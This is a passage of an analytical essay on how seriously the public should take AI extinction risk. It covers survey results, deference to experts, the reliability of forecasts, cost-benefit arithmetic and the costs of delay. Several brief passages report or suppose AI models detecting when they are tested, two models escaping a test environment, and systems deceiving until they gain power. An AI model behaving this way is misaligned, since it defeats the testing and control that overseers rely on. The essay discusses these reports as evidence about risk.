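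By this standard, people can reasonably think extinction is a real possibility and still put other problems first. A group of 251 Americans did roughly that when they ranked eight issues. On average, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. But the standard deviation of extinction's rank was 2.7, compared with the 2.3 it would have been if answers had been spread evenly over all eight places, so many people must have put extinction at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

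The median American in the first study thought the world should spend 11 percent of its income on reducing extinction risk, and believed it was spending 2 percent. Eleven percent is a large share for a problem that isn't the top priority, so the 30 percent figure doesn't mean that people want to do nothing about a smaller danger.

Nor is 30 percent a settled principle. When the question mentioned no other issues, 62.7 percent of the same Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. Yet 71.4 percent had set a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that it shouldn't be. The overlap between these two groups must be at least

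$$0.627+0.714-1\approx 0.34$$

so at least a third of the participants contradicted themselves.

Two later control groups gave thresholds of 20 and 22 percent, and an extra question lowered the threshold much further in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. One group was first asked how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people would have to be to become the highest priority. Their median threshold for human extinction was then 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent in the group that was not asked this question. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they chose between spending on extinction risks and spending on health care, education and three other current issues.

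In another experiment, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on weighing the size of a harm by its probability. Their thresholds and priorities were about the same as those of people who hadn't taken it. But their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 percent instead of 12, even though the lesson wasn't about how likely extinction is.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed and don't depend much on their stated probabilities. This fits the finding that some voters expect extinction from AI but rank it low, which a 30 percent threshold can't easily explain. But priorities did differ between the two experiments. On a scale from −3 for the current issues to +3 for extinction risks, the control group averaged +0.54 in the experiment about the city and −0.68 in the one with the lesson, a gap too large to be plausibly due to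 chance. In the city experiment, everyone had just read about a risk that would kill everyone in the world, which may have made extinction seem more pressing. So a vivid description could change people's priorities a good deal, at least for a few minutes, even if arguments about probability may do little to change them.

None of this shows that the public's threshold is right. People may set it high because poverty and illness are already hurting people, or because they doubt that money would prevent extinction. About two thirds agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but Coleman and colleagues didn't ask by how much. Others may not have thought about how much worse the death of everyone is than the death of a city. This is probably true of some of them, since the question about the city halved the threshold.

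Combining the 30 percent with probability estimates from other surveys is also risky. The median American in the survey that Elsey and Moss describe gave a 15 percent chance of extinction from AI alone, three times the 5 percent for all causes in this one. AI can't be more likely to cause extinction than all causes together, so the difference must come from the questions and the samples. Coleman and colleagues used online panels, and most of their interviews are more than three years old. In May 2025, the Oregon Research Institute, which calls the existing research on the subject "scanty", began *The End of the World*, a project with nationally representative surveys.

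### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

People's priorities also depend on how bad they think extinction would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought going from 99 to 100 percent was a greater loss than going from peace to 99 percent, because humanity could recover if some people survived. He expected most people to disagree.

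Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 percent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. In the basic version, more than four fifths of participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Participants who gave this ranking were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad. Other participants saw a changed version of the question.

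| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a long and wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate victims. In their view, people feel less strongly about zebras, or about humans who survive but can't have children, and so find it easier to think about what happens afterwards. The American result for sterility supports this only weakly, because its difference from the result for the basic question could be due to chance.

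With about 8 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion and the larger one 1.6 billion more. The usual answer, that the first difference is greater, is therefore right if only those deaths count. Whether to also count people who would otherwise live in the future is a moral question. People who had made reducing such risks their main cause seem to have counted them, since 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder.

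The result for a wonderful future is weak evidence of what most people would think after reflection, because they don't expect such a future. In a preliminary study, 183 Americans thought the future would be only about as good as the present. The reminder is a fairer test, though it mentioned that humanity could have a long future but not that it could be bad. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first difference was at least as great. In a blog post about the study, Schubert (2019) says people's views on this may be rather unstable, partly because most haven't thought about it much.

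People may value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a small population that lasts a long time, such as a million people alive at any time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner.

Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to worry about any AI disaster that would kill billions, whether or not anyone survives. Caring about future generations too would give that person much more reason to single out extinction, even if their probability estimates stayed the same.

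## The argument that the public should follow expert opinion

Few people have the time or training to work out for themselves how likely AI is to kill everyone. They are in the same position with vaccines and bridges, where they usually rely on deference: they adopt the experts' belief because the experts hold it, without judging the evidence themselves. For AI, deference leads to a short argument that public concern is too low:

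1. People who aren't experts on a question should defer to those who are.
2. The relevant experts give a catastrophe from AI a probability that is too high to ignore.
3. The public believes the probability is lower, or behaves as if it were.
4. So the public should be more concerned.

Anyone who accepts the three premises should probably accept the conclusion. But all three are harder to defend for AI than for vaccines.

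### Who the relevant experts are

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between experts who contradict each other. The novice can't become an expert in time, so he has to judge the experts instead of the question. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

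Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, experts have many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. In the weak sense, they only know the existing evidence and what other researchers think of it. Astronomers are experts on eclipses in the strong sense. Many people are experts on extinction from AI in the weak sense, but it is hard to show that anyone is in the strong sense.

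At least four groups could claim to be the relevant experts. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Safety specialists have studied how AI could escape human control, though many entered the field because they were already worried. Forecasters are practised at estimating probabilities but often know little about AI. Economists study how societies absorb new technology, so they know more about jobs than about whether an AI system would resist being shut down.

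The choice between these groups matters a lot. In Field's survey, people rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The survey included so few safety researchers that their average is rough, but it is far below the other two. Sceptics tended to know less about safety research, while the most worried participants were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning methods. Each side can therefore claim, with some justification, that the other doesn't know the subject.

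It may matter less whether a layperson asks a computer scientist or an economist. In the first forecasts from its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. But those forecasts were mostly about AI progress and its effects on society, so the groups might still disagree about extinction.

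### Averaging, picking a winner or suspending judgment

A layperson who finds the experts divided could take the average of their estimates. This seems fair, but the result depends on which experts she includes. Suppose she consults ten experts, and each gives the estimate of either the worried group (20 percent) or the sceptical group (0.12 percent) from the Forecasting Research Institute's project with people who disagreed about AI:

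| Worried experts | Sceptical experts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.1% | 0.12% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 16.0% | 20% | 7.2% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten estimates together and takes the tenth root, which gives high estimates less influence. Depending on the mix of experts and the method, the layperson could report anything from about one in 800 to one in five, even if every expert's estimate stays the same. No mix is obviously correct either. Counting every AI researcher equally would give safety specialists little weight because their field is much smaller, but they have studied the question most.

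The ordinary mean does support one conclusion that doesn't depend much on the mix. If the worried group gets a share $w$ of the weight, the mean reaches 1 percent when

$$20w+0.12(1-w)=1$$

and so $w\approx 0.044$. Someone who gives the worried experts even a twentieth of the weight ends up above 1 percent. But the mean is also easy for a few extreme answers to distort. One person in a hundred who says 99 percent raises it by about a point, whether or not he has good reasons.

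She could instead follow the experts with the best track records, which Goldman thinks may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people can't judge it now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. An astronomer who has often been right in predictions like this has shown that she knows something other people don't.

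Predictions about AI's abilities can build up a record in the same way. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI did reach that level by 2025. But nobody could confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so a layperson has to hope that people who are good at short-run forecasts are also good at predicting extinction.

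The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' accuracy on 38 short-run questions with their beliefs about long-run dangers, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. A layperson therefore can't decide whether to side with the worried or the sceptics by following the forecasters who were most accurate on those questions.

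The same results do give her a reason not to rely on her own hunches. In a sample of educated members of the public, a typical person would have ranked near the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants on the short-run questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was clearly more accurate than individual forecasts. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, so even people who forecast much better than the public may not be very good at it.

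Her remaining option is to suspend judgment. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) supports this option, questioning whether novices who try to settle experts' disputes reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. Goldman is less pessimistic, calling his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Listening to the arguments probably won't settle the question for a layperson, since few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds after months of debate, even though the organisers paid them to persuade each other.

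Someone who can't choose between estimates of 0.12 percent and 20 percent can reasonably suspend judgment, but that doesn't give them a reason to act as if the chance were zero. Similarly, a juror who can't tell which of two engineers is right about a bridge hasn't learned that the bridge is safe.

### When agreement adds evidence

It is tempting to break the deadlock by counting how many experts have warned about AI. Goldman shows why this can mislead. A warning from one expert should raise a listener's belief that the danger is serious according to the ratio

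$$\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{serious danger})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{no serious danger})}$$

Suppose the listener starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 9, and each expert is twice as likely to give a warning if it is serious than if it isn't. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. A second, independent warning doubles them again to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. But if the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, then once the first has given a warning, the second will too, whether or not the danger is serious, so the listener should stay at 18 percent.

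A second expert's agreement adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when she is right. This is true even if he agrees with her only 40 percent of the time.

The philosopher David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle isn't always true. It could fail, for instance, if people choose carefully whom to follow, because winning over careful followers is some evidence that a leader is reliable.

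Warnings about AI are only partly independent, because researchers read the same papers and often know each other. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, three of its safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed his account. Their support is weaker evidence than support from three strangers at different companies would be, but stronger than support from people who merely shared his post, because the three have seen the company from the inside.

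The size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his warning more likely to be true. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (2026). Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg suggests that an availability cascade may explain part of the difference. In such a cascade, people find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it to others. A false warning can spread this way as easily as a true one.

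### Do the probabilities have any basis?

Even if a layperson knew which experts to follow, the experts' estimates might be little more than guesses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

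One way to estimate the risk from AI is to look at similar cases, as car insurers do with past accidents, but nothing like the invention of superintelligence has happened before. Another is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do something like this for huge asteroid impacts, because they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how the frequency falls as size increases. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

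Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is not enough reason to trust her estimates of rare dangers, because it may not reveal that she exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that she never goes below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

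This is a strong objection to treating 1 percent as different from one in a million, but it is weaker for larger probabilities. In their calculation, the number of forecasts needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. If she never went below 10 percent, about ten thousand forecasts would be enough to expose her, which is still far more than the 38 questions the tournament has resolved so far.

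Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score can also raise estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 percent about something that then happens. A forecaster unsure of her estimate therefore has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, arguing that people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof.

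Later evidence has weakened two parts of their case. They wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve trust, the superforecasters' do, not the AI experts', but the tournament's short-run results later gave little reason to prefer the superforecasters. They also wrote that little evidence could change anyone's mind about the risk. Since then, according to Lichtenberg, two OpenAI models have reportedly escaped a closed testing environment. Such an escape is evidence about whether companies can control their systems, though it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

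Their objection is also only to governments using the forecasts to limit people's freedom. They don't mind companies or individuals using them. They think a government has to be able to justify such limits to the people burdened by them. A citizen deciding how worried to be doesn't owe anyone such a justification, though she should still care whether the forecasts are reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to make the danger worse, and reject them. A commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

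Grace answers more generally that the guesses of thousands of researchers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that claim were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. She adds that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that rushes a technology is guessing that the harms will be small, even if it never writes down a number.

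Grace doubts that researchers who say 5 percent really mean a tiny chance, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0 or 1.

Her reply shows that confidence in AI's safety lacks expert support. It doesn't show that the chance is 5 percent rather than half a percent, and she doesn't claim that it does. She thinks the right response is usually urgent, more careful analysis rather than action based on the exact figures. Thomas Dietterich, who criticized her survey, made a similar recommendation, telling Scientific American that someone should fund research to assess each risk and benefit carefully.

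### What the speakers gain and lose

Some people suspect that AI companies encourage fear for their own benefit. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors, and strict rules could burden small competitors more than large companies. If these motives explain the warnings, a layperson should discount them.

Goldman agrees that a speaker's interests are legitimate evidence, and cites a study of published research on cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of the research funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of the research funded by drug companies. If AI companies behave like drug companies, they are likely to play down the dangers of their products, so a warning from one of their employees should count for more. The suspicion that warnings are marketing is more plausible for a chief executive who speaks vaguely about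 awesome power than for Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and said publicly that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

Warnings are harder still to dismiss as marketing when the speaker has given up money. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares in the company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he has accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to raise their value. Some more senior people may have given up less money by leaving.

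Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Axios notes that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and presumably already owned their shares.

Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. He also said that AI models now detect when researchers are testing them. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what insiders believe, and of the pressure they work under, than of the chance of extinction.

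Resignations also give a one-sided picture of opinion inside the companies, since employees who think the danger is small and stay in their jobs don't make the news. A letter from July 2026 gives a better idea of how common worry is. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, though someone could sign that letter without expecting extinction.

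People outside the companies have interests too. Goldman warns that a whole research field may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and safety researchers would find it harder to raise money if everyone thought AI was safe. Researchers who own shares in AI companies have the opposite incentive. A layperson has some reason to discount both groups, so she can rarely decide whom to believe from their interests alone.

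### Does the public expect less than the experts?

If the public adopted AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent, many people would become less worried, because the median American gives a higher figure. Frank would have to lower his estimate from 60 percent, while Ruth already says 5 percent and wouldn't have to change hers.

Others would have to become more worried, including Priya, who thinks the chance is one in a million, and the many Americans who say it is only about 1 percent. Deferring to experts would therefore bring the public's estimates closer together but might not raise the typical one. The argument works better for smaller disasters, because the public gives them a lower chance than experts do.

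The comparison also depends on the answer format, since the public's estimates were almost a million times lower when people gave odds instead of percentages. If the lower estimates are what people believe, the public expects far less danger than the experts report expecting.

Grace doubts that the effect would last, since researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI don't give lower estimates than those who have thought little about them. The researchers also answered in percentages, and their own estimates might fall if they gave odds instead. Comparing the public's odds with the researchers' percentages would exaggerate the difference.

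It is easier to defend the premise that the public *behaves* as if the chance were lower, because even people who think extinction is likely seldom put AI among their top issues. But deferring to AI experts wouldn't necessarily lead them to rank it higher. Most researchers in Grace's survey wanted society to prioritize safety research more, but few in O'Donovan's survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. A voter who followed these researchers would support more safety research and worry mainly about misuse.

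AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how much a society should spend on AI safety instead of hospitals. That depends partly on values and partly on what the money would achieve in each case. A voter who already thinks extinction is likely won't become more alarmed when she hears that researchers put the chance at 5 percent. If her priorities are wrong, it may be because she gives the loss too little weight or wrongly assumes that nobody can prevent it, and the experts' probability estimates can't correct either mistake.

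## The argument from the size of the possible loss

Another argument for giving AI risk more priority is based on how much people could lose. An AI catastrophe would kill hundreds of millions of people or more, the chance of one is too high to ignore, and society can lower that chance without giving up too much. Society should therefore give the danger far more priority than it does now.

The argument relies on expected loss, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of 800 million deaths is an expected loss of 8 million lives. A danger can therefore deserve a lot of attention even if it will probably never happen, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But even a large expected loss doesn't justify spending money on a danger that nobody can reduce.

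### AI compared with road accidents

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Such an event would kill at least a tenth of the people alive. If everyone is equally exposed, each person's chance of dying in it is at least

$$0.01\times 0.10=0.001$$

or 0.1 percent. Spread over the four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, that is about 1 in 4,000 a year.

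*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1 in 9,300 of a population of about 340 million. Deaths are still falling, and were 2.5 percent lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, as Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. On these figures, AI is more than twice as dangerous to the average American as traffic.

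If AI progress is slow, the same experts give a catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.08 percent chance. Each person's risk is then about 1 in 50,000 a year, a fifth of the risk from traffic, and the conclusion reverses. The experts' estimates for later dates show the same split:

| Period | Yearly risk of death, slow progress | Yearly risk of death, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
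| To 2050 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| To 2100 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| American roads, 2025 | 1 in 9,300 | 1 in 9,300 |

The two risks are equal for the period to 2030 if the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.43 percent. Someone who trusts both of the experts' estimates would reach that figure if they gave rapid progress a 38 percent chance.

All the AI figures in the table are minimums, because they are based on a catastrophe that kills only a tenth of humanity. If it killed half on average, the risk to 2030 under slow progress would be about the same as the risk from traffic.

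Americans accept speed limits, crash tests and seat-belt laws to reduce a 1 in 9,300 annual risk of dying in a crash. Anyone who expects rapid AI progress therefore can't easily dismiss the danger from AI as too small to bother with. But decades of evidence show that seat belts save lives, and there is no comparable evidence for AI safety measures.

### What a statistical life is worth

Governments compare the cost of safety measures with their benefits by using the value of a statistical life. This is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one death on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate these amounts by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much more employers pay for dangerous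 work.

The current value of a statistical life in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. At the current value, removing a 0.1 percent risk of death is worth $14,200 to each American and $4.8 trillion to the country. Removing the slow-progress risk is worth about $390 billion. AI can therefore justify a lot of public spending even if it is less dangerous than traffic.

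These amounts are upper limits, since no programme would remove the whole risk. A programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth $48 billion if progress is rapid and $3.9 billion if it is slow.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such an event at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade. By this estimate, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such an event within ten years.

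They then consider a set of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new diseases, better verification of nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. For each American, that lowers the risk of death by about 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, a value of $7 million per life and a 7 percent yearly discount on future benefits, the precautions are worth

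$$\frac{0.00055\times 330\text{ million}\times 7\text{ million}}{1.07^{10}}\approx 646\text{ billion}$$

dollars, which is well above their cost. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose a low value of life and a high discount rate. With the assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

This is a strong result for the whole set, but at most $10 billion of the spending is for AI research. Nearly all the rest goes to preventing pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley think would be worthwhile even against diseases no worse than COVID-19. The AI research therefore has to be judged separately. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion would be well spent if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems achievable, though nobody has measured it.

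### How much of national income?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

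In Jones's model, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the optimal amount averaged 8.1 percent, although it was zero in a third of them.

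These percentages look far too high, even on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The equation seems to include the cost of only one of the ten years.

Correcting this has the same effect in the model as dividing the risk by ten. A 1 percent risk would then justify no spending, which is the result Jones reports for 0.1 percent. It would take a 5 percent risk to justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP, his result for 0.5 percent.

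The simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. If avoiding the whole 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, removing a tenth of it is worth $10,000, or about 1.2 percent of GDP a year for a decade. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year is therefore reasonable if it removes about a tenth of the risk, but in Jones's model it would remove only about a thirtieth.

### Do these results depend on future generations?

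None of the calculations so far depends on counting people who aren't born yet. The comparison with roads counts only people alive today, and so does Jones's main estimate. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the years of life their precautions would save belong to Americans already alive. Those years alone are worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the precautions would cost.

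Counting future people makes the case stronger. When Jones adds a future population as large as today's, the recommended spending in the model rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, though the same problem with the cost affects both figures.

Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, often argue that preventing extinction matters because so many people could live later. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments. It could justify cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents would restart civilisation after a disaster, and most voters would reject that. A government that considers only the people alive now can still justify much more prevention, but it has less reason to pay for refuges that mainly help later generations.

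### Is the probability high enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives reasons for thinking it might be zero. They call a catastrophe caused by AI systems pursuing the wrong goals a "speculative risk", meaning that researchers don't yet know whether there is any real risk. Astronomers had the same kind of uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which.

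"AI as Normal Technology" argues that companies will find dangerous systems early, because a system has to work reliably on small tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. No company would give control of a factory to a robot that steals paperclips when told to get them as quickly as possible. A system might also behave well only until it gains power, but the paper treats such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine how the system works inside and surround it with several layers of protection.

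However, a risk that might be zero still has an expected loss. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI can't cause a catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that it can, and that if it can, the risk is 10 percent. The overall risk is then 1 percent, the same figure as in the comparison with roads. A 2 percent chance of an asteroid impact was a good reason to keep measuring, even though the true risk might have been zero.

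Early tests are also less reassuring if AI models can detect when researchers are testing them, as Jacob Coxon says they now can. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several other parts of the argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely even if its goals are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the risks of terrorism and cyberwarfare, which could cause a catastrophe without any AI system pursuing goals of its own.

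The philosopher David Thorstad questions a different part of the case for danger. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticises the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are vastly more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs very strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
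- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit how far computer hardware can improve.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, for example at chess and weather forecasting.

These are good reasons to doubt that an AI system will become all-powerful within days. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other critics, agrees that the most extreme scenarios are very unlikely but argues that AI could still improve itself enough in a short time to affect safety. Diminishing returns don't rule this out, because a growing number of AI researchers could make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

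The comparison with roads doesn't depend on such an explosion. In the experts' rapid scenario, AI only has to match or surpass the best humans by 2030, and the catastrophe only has to kill a tenth of humanity. Thorstad points out that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon to kill people would probably fall far short of ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. This is a good reason to separate extinction from smaller catastrophes, but a nuclear war could still kill billions.

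He also argues that if powerful AI is far away, later generations may be better able to deal with it, since they will know more and have more money. This reason to wait was more persuasive before AI progress outpaced the experts' forecasts.

### Would precautions work?

The weakest premise is probably that society can lower the risk at an acceptable cost, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars would lower it. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction with a thought experiment. They imagine many possible versions of the world in 2025 and claim that their precautions would prevent a catastrophe within ten years in at least one of every thousand. Even this modest-sounding claim is a guess, and if the true reduction were 0.06 points, the plan would fail their cautious test.

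Under Jones's main assumptions, spending $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect from the same amount. The comparison isn't exact, because Shulman and Thornley divide the money among three dangers and most of it goes to pandemics. But a difference this large affects the conclusion more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $14 million.

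Some precautions could make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. They expect these policies to concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if a single safeguard fails. They admit that their own preference for wide access could make a superintelligent system harder to control. If a policy is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

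This is a strong objection to particular policies, but not to giving AI more priority. The same essay supports research on risks, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue more forcefully for such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology products. They note that the most capable downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can't gain much time. They reject most restrictions on AI companies, but their position on public spending is fairly close to Shulman and Thornley's.

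### What delay would cost

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits, some of which could save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point would save at least 8 million lives on average, so the delay would have to lower that chance by 0.75 points to save as many lives as it lost.

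That reduction might be realistic if the risk this century is 10 percent, as the experts estimate for rapid progress. It would be much harder to achieve if the risk is 2 percent, as they estimate for slow progress, because a year's delay would then have to remove more than a third of the risk. Two considerations favour delay, though. Most of the people AI would save from disease would be old, while a catastrophe would kill people of all ages. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a reduction of 0.075 percentage points would be enough.

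In an earlier paper, Jones asked what chance of AI killing everyone would be acceptable if it raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. He found that people could reasonably accept quite large risks if AI also made them live longer. But this result assumes a choice between taking the risk now and giving up the benefits. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* extends that work by adding economic growth from sources other than AI and the option of pausing to work on safety, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

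Restrictions can also block benefits that nobody foresees. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it. Courts and later governments removed many of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Restrictions on AI have already begun to cause some losses of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

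The harm from delaying AI is a reason to be careful about pauses and bans. It is little reason to oppose safety research or better defences for hospitals, which needn't slow AI development.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

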